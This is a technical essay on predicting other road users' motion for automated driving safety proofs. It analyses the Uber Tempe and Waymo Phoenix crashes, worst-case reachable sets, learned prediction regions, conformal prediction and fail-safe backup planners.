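A braking bus is about the simplest situation that a worst-case set has to cover. The bus's rear section was clearly visible, so a program that computed the set from that section's measured position and speed would have allowed for a sudden stop.

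The program would still make the mistake, however, if it took the bus's position and speed from the front section, which it could no longer see. Suppose the bus was travelling at 8 m/s when its front disappeared from view, and then braked at 2 m/s² for two seconds. It has covered 12 metres and slowed to 4 m/s, so even with hard braking at 8 m/s² it would stop no sooner than 13 metres from where it began to slow. The program still places the bus at 16 metres, moving at 8 m/s, and so calculates that it could stop no sooner than 20 metres. The predicted region is correct for those inputs, but it begins 7 metres too far ahead.

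The joint in an articulated bus can cause another error, because SPOT, the prediction program from Munich, gives each vehicle a rigid outline. When the bus pulls out, its front section points into the lane while the rear section still points along the kerb. If the rear section is 9 metres long and at 20 degrees to the front, its far end is 3.1 metres, or most of a lane's width, to the side of where a single straight outline would put it.

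The program can easily avoid this error by treating the two sections as separate vehicles and ignoring the joint. It then predicts some impossible motions, such as the two sections driving apart, but these don't invalidate the proof.

### A towed pickup that two cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along the shared turning lane in the middle of the road. It was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

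Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that both contacts were at low relative speeds and that nobody was injured. Neither car had passengers. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The pickup kept facing one way while moving another. Neither document says where the software predicted the pickup would go. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January.

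Waymo's claim that such an encounter is exceptionally rare is plausible, but the second collision shows why this is only limited reassurance. Both cars had the same fault, so they were likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, whereas a group of human drivers would have made different ones.

SPOT would have handled the pickup's direction of travel. Its disc of possible positions depends on the vehicle's measured velocity, not on which way the vehicle faces. The lane model forbids reversing, but SPOT would have dropped that rule for the pickup, as it did on the Munich drives for a vehicle that appeared to be reversing.

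The pickup's outline is a greater risk. Suppose the pickup is 6 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the program treats it as pointing the way it moves. The program then calculates that it will take up a strip of road 2 metres wide. If the pickup is actually turned 30 degrees from its direction of travel, it takes up 4.7 metres, almost 1.4 metres more on each side, and the extra width reaches into the next lane.

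SPOT allows for vehicles that turn, and at 50 km/h its region would include this angle from 0.9 seconds ahead. A plan to drive past would therefore probably have failed the check before the cars touched, but only by luck, because the allowance is meant for steering, not for sideways travel.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The only fatal crash of these also has the most detailed record. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. Uber's poor safety practices, weak state oversight and the woman's decision to cross there contributed to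 the crash.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first gave each object a class, which determined the object's goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

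| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
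| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

She was in fact walking steadily from left to right the whole time. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, its possible goals for pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed only if it had kept her in the same class for long enough.

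The software planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far for that to work, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed the software to delay its response by one second in such emergencies, to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

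Besides the one-second delay, the software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. A correct prediction two seconds earlier would have helped far more than removing the delay or raising the limit.

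Uber also changed its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the new software handles this particular scene, which its developers had studied for months.

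### The right motion in the wrong region

The lane widths that NTSB gives imply that the woman walked at about 1.7 m/s, an ordinary pace below SPOT's default limit of 2 m/s for pedestrians. She was already on the road when the sensors detected her, so SPOT would have dropped its rule that pedestrians stay off the road. With her correct class and speed, SPOT would have predicted a set that contained her whole path. The car needed about 31 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as 1.7 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time.

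A prediction based on physical limits would still have included the pedestrian's position, even if it had used the wrong class for her. Someone who walks in a straight line at a steady speed stays at the centre of SPOT's disc of possible positions, whether the program classifies them as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a lorry.

The traffic rules attached to the class are more dangerous, especially the rule about the safe gap ahead of the ego vehicle. SPOT removes this gap from the predicted region of a vehicle or bicycle, but not of a pedestrian. At the test car's speed, with the default reaction delay of one second and an object that isn't moving along the road, the gap is about 44 metres. The woman entered the car's lane when the car was about 28 metres away, so if SPOT had treated her as a car, it would have removed the ground she was about to step on from her predicted region.

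It would have restored that ground once she was in the lane. By then the car would have needed 30 metres to stop but had only 28. The car would have reached her path at about 19 km/h instead of 63, perhaps after she had cleared it. That would have been much better than what happened, but it isn't what the proof guarantees.

Losing her earlier positions causes a different error. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, couldn't give a velocity for an object that the software treated as new. A set-based program has to assume a starting velocity, and the table shows the result of each choice under the default pedestrian limits.

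| Distance in her walking direction | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where she really was | 1.7 m | 3.4 m | 5.1 m |
| Edge of the region, speed measured as 1.7 m/s | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.0 m |
| Edge of the region, unknown speed taken as zero | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Edge of the region, unknown speed taken as anything up to 2 m/s | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.0 m |

If the program treats the pedestrian's unknown speed as zero, she is outside the predicted region the whole time. She stays inside it if the program allows for every speed and direction, as it does for hidden road users, but the region then extends equally far on every side of her and blocks a lot of road behind her.

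### A checker that inherits the planner's mistakes

Pek and Althoff's safety layer makes its own prediction, but it starts from the same list of detected road users as the planner. If that list identifies a pedestrian as a car, both the planner and the safety layer are wrong about her. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards meant to back each other up.

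John McDermid raised this objection to a layer that shares the planner's sensors. In comments to the Science Media Centre, he gave the Tempe crash as an example of how misclassifying a road user leads to a wrong prediction.

If a planner and an independent checker each misjudge a dangerous road user once in 10,000 encounters, both misjudge the same one only once in 100 million. If they share one list, both fail once in 10,000, and the checker doesn't help against this kind of mistake. Even with separate sensors, if one misjudgement in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as fog, they fail together about once in a million encounters.

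The layer accepts a range for a measurement, such as a speed "between 1 and 2 m/s", but only a single label for a road user's class. That label determines which rules apply. Ron Chrisley complained to the Science Media Centre that the layer ignores uncertainty, and he seems to be right about classes.

The same weakness affects simpler methods. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) points out that a safe-distance rule guarantees nothing if the sensors miss the car in front, and proposes grading detection software by the harm its mistakes could do. The method uses a recording in which the true position of every object is known, and predicts movements for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. If the software missed an object that comes closer than the safe distance, the score falls according to how bad the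 collision would be, down to zero for a probable death. This can show a developer which mistakes matter before the car is on the road, but it can't warn the car while it drives, because the true positions aren't known then.

### Possible defences and their costs

Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into Uber's test car, with a separate radar and camera, and it might have saved the woman. Uber switched it off whenever the company's own software was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

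Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get across. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors. But according to the NTSB, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

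After the crash, Uber removed the obstacles to running both systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system has priority in which situation. Running both still requires extra sensors, which cost money, and adds a second source of false alarms. An emergency brake also does not offer the kind of guarantee that set-based planning does, because it acts only when a collision is close.

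Another defence is to give an unclassified object the widest bounds of any class. The program would combine the regions that a pedestrian, a cyclist and a vehicle could reach, and apply a traffic rule only if it holds for all three. Combining only the classes that the software has already tried would not be enough, because in Tempe it tried vehicle, bicycle and other, but never pedestrian, which was the correct class.

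Applying the vehicle limit to unidentified objects would greatly reduce safe speeds on an ordinary street. Suppose an unidentified object is standing still 2 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's path. Under the pedestrian limit of 1 m/s², the object needs two seconds to reach the path, and a vehicle with the brakes assumed above can pass at 49 km/h with stopping still guaranteed. Under the vehicle limit of 8 m/s², the object needs only 0.7 seconds, and the safe speed drops to 12 km/h. The ego vehicle would have to slow to 12 km/h for every bin and rubbish bag that its software failed to recognise.

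An object's size can rule out some classes, since something half a metre across isn't a car. Size wouldn't have identified the class in Tempe, because a bicycle seen from the side is about as long as a small car is wide. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the physical limits for the most likely class but drop all the rules about lanes and gaps until the class has been stable for a second or two. That would have kept the woman inside the predicted region if her speed had been measured correctly.

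Larger initial sets protect against errors in heading and speed. If the program assumes that a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide could face in any direction, it has to keep clear of a circle 5.4 metres across. The circle reaches almost a metre into the lanes on both sides, so the ego vehicle could hardly overtake anything. It makes more sense to allow for every heading only when a vehicle's heading and direction of travel keep differing, as the pickup's did in Phoenix, which the software can detect without new sensors.

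All these measures make the car brake unnecessarily more often, which Uber had tried to avoid by programming a one-second delay into its software. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the tests did not show whether false alarms would have increased at 45 mph, the speed the car had been driving in Tempe.

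## Replacing worst-case bounds with bounds learned from behaviour

The precautions against a wrong class or heading all enlarge a region that is already large. After three seconds, the worst-case region for one car at 50 km/h covers 37 metres of its lane, although the car is usually within a few metres of where it would be at a steady speed. Researchers have therefore tried to compute smaller regions from how people actually drive.

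If the program assumes that the driver won't speed up or slow down at more than 1 m/s², the region after three seconds is 9 metres long instead of 37, which gives the ego vehicle far more room. The 8 m/s² limit comes from what tyres and roads allow, but the 1 m/s² limit comes from how drivers have behaved so far, so a driver can exceed it at any time. The proof still holds for a driver who stays within the smaller limit.

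### Limits learned from one driver

The simplest approach is to watch a single car and assume that its driver will keep driving the same way. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this using only the car's measured position and speed, without a map or training data. Every 0.2 seconds, a Kalman filter estimates the two things the driver controls, which are the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves.

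The program keeps the last five pairs of values, which cover one second of driving, and finds a compact zonotope that contains all five. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A computer can enlarge this shape and move it forward in time with very little computation. The program adds a small margin and computes every position the car could reach in the next two seconds if the driver keeps choosing from this set of controls. It discards older values so that a bend the car has already left doesn't enlarge the prediction on the straight that follows.

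Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues tested this on one simulated car driving around a grid of streets for 30 seconds. Of the 1,500 predicted sets, 89.13% contained the car's position. Coverage was 100% up to 0.4 seconds ahead, but fell to 90.67% at one second and 76.67% at two. Most of the misses came as the car began or ended a turn, because the last second of driving contained no sign of the next manoeuvre.

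The propagation step encloses every motion that the estimated controls allow, but it doesn't guarantee that those controls include the driver's real ones. In this test, they did 90% of the time. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues don't consider the misses critical, because the program makes a new prediction before the later steps arrive. That is a weak defence for a moving car, because if its brakes need 0.3 seconds to act, a forecast that is reliable for 0.4 seconds leaves it almost no time to slow down. The study didn't connect the predictor to a planner, so it couldn't show what the misses would lead to.

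Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, include a planner. They represent a driver's accelerations by an ellipse that starts deliberately too small, with limits of 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it. When a measured acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program replaces the ellipse with the smallest one that contains both the old ellipse and the new measurement, so the ellipse never shrinks.

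The planner uses the ellipse to compute where the driver could be over the next four seconds. It then plans two trajectories at once. One is efficient and assumes that other vehicles keep their speed. The other is a contingency plan that avoids the whole predicted region. The two must be identical for the first 0.4 seconds, so the ego vehicle can start driving efficiently and still be able to switch to the contingency plan.

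In the main test, a car from a recording of American motorway traffic moved one lane to the right, paused, and then cut in just as the ego vehicle arrived. Yang and colleagues varied the ego vehicle's distance and ran each planner 33 times.

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance to another vehicle | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep their speed | 9 | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
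| Others keep their speed, older planner (ST-RHC) | 6 | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s |
| Fixed limits of 3 m/s² | 0 | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned limits, single trajectory | 0 | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Learned limits with a contingency plan | 0 | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

The ego vehicle was faster only when the planner combined learned limits with a second trajectory. With learned limits and a single trajectory, it was slower than with fixed limits, though that planner also used a different solver. There were no collisions in the 33 runs, but all of them were variations of one cut-in, so they provide little evidence about safety in other situations. The planner also worked on two one-tenth-scale robots and at a simulated junction, where the ego vehicle passed within 0.55 metres of another vehicle.

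Yang and colleagues prove that a safe contingency plan will continue to exist, but only if the ellipse doesn't need updating while the plan lasts. This requires the driver's acceleration to stay within the ellipse for at least four seconds. The theorems also assume a looser setting of the safety constraint and more flexible curves than the tests used. One could restore the original guarantee by starting with an ellipse that contains every physically possible acceleration. But since the ellipse never shrinks, the program would have nothing to learn and would be an ordinary worst-case planner.

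### Ten calm seconds, then hard braking

Suppose a driver ahead has travelled at 25 m/s for ten seconds and has never sped up or slowed down by more than 0.5 m/s². Both methods will have learned a limit of roughly 0.5 m/s². If a deer then runs onto the road and the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the braking will be about 16 times the learned limit.

After one second, the car is 4 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed, but the predicted region extends only 0.25 metres back from that point. After two seconds, the car is 16 metres behind and the region extends back by 1 metre. The region is too small because it was learned from the driver's calm behaviour on a road without deer.

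The learned limit allows the ego vehicle to get too close before any braking starts. With the response time and brakes from the car-following example, a gap of half a metre would be enough behind a driver who never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 10 metres instead, and the driver ahead brakes in an emergency. The ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 6 m/s². It still hits the other car about two seconds after the emergency began, at a speed difference of 26 km/h.

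Both programs detect the braking within a few tenths of a second and enlarge the region, but by then the ego vehicle needs about 25 metres to stop and has only 10. Its contingency plan doesn't help, because the planner checked it against the same learned limit. A longer period of calm driving beforehand would make matters worse if the program treated it as evidence that the driver never brakes.

After a car brakes hard, the ellipse includes hard braking for as long as the program tracks that car, but the zonotope excludes it again after one second of calm driving. The same driver could then brake harder than the zonotope allows for.

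### Computing only the part that points at the ego vehicle

In *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, Das and Ornik (2026) make the region smaller mainly to save computing time. They reason that a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle can move towards the ego vehicle, so the direction that matters is from the other vehicle to the ego vehicle, whichever way the other vehicle is travelling.

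For a region $S$ and a direction $d$ of length one, the quantity they want is

$$\rho_S(d) = \max_{x \in S} d^\top x$$

which is how far the region extends in that direction. Calculating the region is slow because the program doesn't know exactly how the other vehicle responds to its controls. In their example, the effect of steering could be up to 18% stronger or weaker than in the standard model. The usual method encloses the motions of all possible versions of the vehicle at once. Das and Ornik instead pick one version that gets nearly as far towards the ego vehicle as any other, and compute the region for that one alone.

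Computing the small region took 0.154 seconds per vehicle, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full region. In a simulation with two other vehicles, the ego vehicle replanned every 0.4 seconds, which was enough time to compute two small regions but not one full region. The small regions are faster only when the planner needs to check one or two directions, because the full region, once computed, covers every direction.

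In the directions that Das and Ornik report, the small region fell short of the full one by at most 4.8%, or about 9 centimetres on their small vehicle. The planner added a margin of 28 centimetres. The only proven step is the part of the choice of version that concerns the effect of the controls. The rest relies on measurements, and Das and Ornik say that the region doesn't enclose every possible motion.

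The bigger weakness is to the sides, where the small region can fall well short of the full one. An ego vehicle that swerves around another vehicle leaves the line the program used for its calculation and enters the area the calculation left out. The method also assumes that the other driver's acceleration stays within 0.48 m/s² of its current value, although the simulated vehicles can reach 1.4 m/s². A sudden stop would therefore fall outside the full region too. The method seems most useful for quickly rejecting bad plans, with a full calculation for the plan the vehicle is about to carry out.

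### Regions learned from many drivers

A few seconds of observation don't show how a driver will behave in an emergency, but a large set of recordings includes other drivers who braked or swerved. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to draw an ellipse around each forecast position. The training penalised large ellipses and those that left the true position outside. The ellipses contained the true position in 96.9% of cases one second ahead and 81.1% at four seconds, by which time they had grown to more than five times their initial area.

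An ellipse wastes space when a car might either turn or go straight on, because it must also cover the ground in between. *FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can predict separate areas instead. It takes the map and the last second of motion of the vehicles in the scene, and produces eight moving polygons for the next two seconds. The predicted region is the union of these polygons.

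The network generates the polygons by flow matching. During training, the researchers mix the numbers that describe a recorded future with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns which way to change them to get from the noise to the recording. To make a prediction, it starts with pure noise and applies the learned changes in two steps. Eight fixed samples of noise give the eight polygons. Further training penalises the network for the total area of the polygons' union and for any part of the real car that lies outside it, with most weight on the worst cases.

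When Dong and colleagues penalised the area of each polygon separately, coverage over two seconds fell from 99.3% to 26.0%, because each polygon shrank regardless of what the others covered.

They tested the network on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data. A prediction counted as correct only if the car's whole outline stayed inside the region at all 20 time steps. They then placed a simulated ego vehicle in each scene and recorded how often it got through without colliding, leaving the road or running out of feasible plans.

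| Method | Coverage over 2 seconds | Average area, as a multiple of the car's own | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloCOS | 99.3% | 3.10 | 85.6% |
| Ellipses, adapted from Shao and colleagues | 98.8% | 3.98 | 59.1% |
| Regions drawn from predicted probabilities (FORCE-OPT) | 69.7% | 2.18 | 85.2% |
| Forecast paths with a margin (TrajFlow) | 91.6% | 3.62 | 48.8% |
| Traffic-rule sets, adapted from Koschi and Althoff | 83.3% | 8.59 | 3.1% |

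The ego vehicle completed as many scenes with FORCE-OPT as with FloCOS, even though FORCE-OPT's predicted regions missed the other car in almost a third of them. Scene completion is therefore a poor measure of whether the prediction was right, because the other car often doesn't come near the ego vehicle.

The planner in this test wasn't built for worst-case prediction, so the very poor result in the last row may not carry over to planners that were. In Pek and Althoff's method, only the backup plan has to avoid the worst-case region, and during the most demanding of the Munich drives a backup existed at 98.36% of the checks. In this test, the ego vehicle's ordinary plan had to stay out of the region altogether for one second and was penalised for entering it during the next. The Munich drives were also easier, since a human had already chosen a sensible speed.

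The worst-case set's coverage of 83.3% is more troubling, because such a set is supposed to contain every position the car could reach. It missed the car about 24 times as often as FloCOS did. Some cars may have left the mapped lanes, as happened near Munich, or the adapted version may differ from the original program.

FloCOS has no such proof. Its construction ensures that each polygon is a proper closed shape, but Dong and colleagues note that this doesn't imply coverage. The 99.3% was measured on one car in each of 1,000 scenes, and seven misses in 1,000 are a lot for a vehicle that makes several predictions a second. The other vehicles replayed their recordings without reacting to the ego vehicle. In two tests with small robots, one head-on and one with a cut-in, the other robot broadcast its exact position.

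The network might do better than the zonotope when the calm driver suddenly brakes, because its training data could include similar emergencies. Its input covers only the last second, so calm driving before that doesn't affect the prediction. The predicted region will extend far enough back only if enough of the recorded drivers braked that hard after a calm second, and the published tests don't report such cases separately.

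### Turning past errors into a guarantee

A measured coverage of 99.3% describes only the scenes in the test. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses such measurements to give a guarantee about the next scene, and it works with any forecasting program. It needs calibration data, which are recordings that the developers didn't use to train the program.

Suppose a developer has 199 recordings of pedestrians and wants 95% coverage. For each recording, the program forecasts a path and then compares it with the real one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, define the error as the greatest distance between the two paths at any moment. The developer sorts the 199 errors by size and takes the one at position

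$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings, $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 190th smallest error. If it is 1.2 metres, the program widens every new forecast by 1.2 metres on all sides, and the planner keeps the ego vehicle out of the resulting tube.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the next pedestrian resembles the recorded ones, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th recorded error is therefore at least 190 in 200, or 95%. This doesn't require knowing how pedestrians decide where to go. The guarantee holds even for a bad forecasting program, though its tube will be very wide.

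The recorded data and the new case must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their statistics. Independent samples from the same kind of traffic satisfy this, but data from a car usually don't. A 20-minute drive with five predictions a second gives 6,000 errors, most of them near copies of the one before. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) deals with this by counting a whole drive as one sample and using only its worst result. The developer then needs at least 19 separate drives for 95% coverage, however many predictions each one contains.

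Higher targets require far more data. Althoff and Dolan mention 99.999% for probabilistic bounds, and at that level the formula gives a tube of finite width only with at least 99,999 independent recordings.

There is also some luck in which recordings the developer happens to have. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have turned up, but a manufacturer calibrates once and then sells thousands of cars with the same setting. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) corrects for this by raising the quantile by

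$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration set is misleading. With 1,000 recordings and a $\beta$ of 5%, the developer has to use the 98.9% quantile to be confident of 95% coverage. With fewer than 600 recordings, the formula asks for more than 100%, so no finite tube passes.

The guarantee is also an average over people. If 4% of pedestrians run, the tubes could miss all of them and still reach 95% coverage. A conformal tube may therefore be too small for a running child even when the method works as intended, whereas a worst-case set is too small for her only if the developer assumed too low a maximum speed.

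### Ten road users at once

A coverage of 95% for each road user sounds better than it is in a busy street. Suppose the ego vehicle has a separate tube for each of ten people. The chance of a miss is at most 5% for each, so the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum:

$$10 \times 5\% = 50\%$$

Without further assumptions, the chance that all ten people stay inside their tubes may therefore be as low as 50%, which happens when no two misses coincide. If the errors are independent, the chance is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. It stays at 95% only if all ten forecasts always miss together, for example because one sensor fault disturbs them all.

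A person may leave the tube on the side away from the ego vehicle, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean a collision. But a planner that relies on the tubes has no guarantee for that moment. To get 95% for the whole group, the developer can require 99.5% for each person, which takes at least 199 recordings and makes every tube wider. Alternatively, the program can calibrate on the largest error among all the people in each scene, which gives a single guarantee for the scene as long as new scenes are about as crowded as the recorded ones.

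### When the car's own plan changes the data

*When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons new traffic can differ from the recorded traffic. The guarantee for a tube calibrated in one city in summer does not apply in another city in fog.

One remedy is to adjust the tube while driving, widening it after every miss and narrowing it slightly after every success. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) switches to such a rule when a statistical test shows that the new data no longer match the old. The guarantee then covers only the average miss rate over time. This offers little protection when a driver brakes for a deer, because the program has to miss once before it widens the tube, and the average can be good even if the program misses every emergency.

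The hardest case to avoid is the one that the ego vehicle causes by changing how it drives. Suppose the developer records pedestrians in front of a car that approaches slowly, and many of them cross. Calibration gives a narrow tube, and the planner uses the extra room to drive faster. Some people now wait, hesitate halfway or run, so the recordings made with the slower car no longer match how people behave. New recordings would give a different tube, which would change the car's driving and therefore people's behaviour again.

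Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by changing the plan in small steps. The car starts with a tube wide enough to be safe, say 2 metres, and drives the same plan many times. From these drives, the program calculates the error that it would need to cover, $q_j$. Before it switches from plan $\pi_j$ to a new plan $\pi_{j+1}$, it adds an allowance for how much people could change their behaviour in response:

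$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T \, \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

The constant $\beta_T$ limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. If the recorded error is 1.2 metres and the change of plan could shift people by 0.3 metres, the next tube extends 1.5 metres on each side. The car can now drive a little more efficiently, and the process repeats. Each round has its own guarantee, unlike in previous methods with repeated updates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter.

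The method depends on knowing $\beta_T$, which is again an assumed bound on human behaviour. It also assumes that people react gradually. That seems doubtful at the kerb, where a slightly slower car can lead someone to cross instead of wait. Three seconds later, that person is 4 metres from where they would have been if they had waited. A bound large enough to include such decisions could make the tube nearly as wide as the worst-case region.

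Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calibrate the tube, drive with it, record how the other vehicles respond, and recalibrate until the results stop changing. They prove that this process converges if each change in the tube causes a smaller change in the next tube. In simulations with two or three vehicles, the method raised the rate of successful runs by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. The coverage guarantee applies only after convergence, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator. The other vehicles in the reported simulations used planning software much like the ego vehicle's own, and the process may not converge as easily with human drivers.

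### Driving on the forecast, with a worst-case backup

Learned predictions do much less harm when the safety proof doesn't depend on them. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, combine two planners to achieve this. One uses a probabilistic forecast and accepts a small chance of collision later in its plan. The other computes a fail-safe trajectory for the worst case.

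At each time step, the probabilistic planner proposes a plan, and the program checks only the plan's first control command, a brief accelerator, brake or steering input. It calculates where the ego vehicle would be after that command and searches for a fail-safe trajectory from there. If it finds one, the vehicle carries out the command. If the probabilistic planner finds no plan, the vehicle carries out the first command of a fail-safe trajectory from its current position. If the program finds no new fail-safe trajectory, the vehicle continues with the stored one, as in Pek and Althoff's method.

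Brüdigam and colleagues prove by the same kind of induction that the vehicle always has a safe trajectory available. The proof doesn't depend on the probabilistic forecast, so a wrong forecast can make the ride jerky or slow but can't leave the vehicle without a safe trajectory. The original guarantee still holds in full under the same conditions, which are that other road users obey the traffic rules the prediction assumes and can't brake harder than the ego vehicle. A FloCOS network or a conformal tube could replace the forecast without affecting the proof.

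The planner by Nyberg and colleagues, which slows down before a blind crest, keeps its guarantee in the same way. The contingency planner by Yang and colleagues looks similar, but its second trajectory avoids only the learned region, so it doesn't keep the guarantee. With the calm driver at 25 m/s, a worst-case backup would have kept the ego vehicle about 25 metres behind from the start, however gently the driver had behaved over the previous ten seconds.

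That also limits what a hybrid can gain. A good forecast helps the ego vehicle choose a lane, slow down early and avoid needless braking. A short backup is also easier to find than a whole plan that avoids the worst case. But at the junction with the oncoming car 60 metres away, the ego vehicle still can't start its three-second turn under the 8 m/s² bound alone. Even if a forecast gives a 99% chance that the other car will slow down, the ego vehicle must wait until a backup exists for the remaining 1%.
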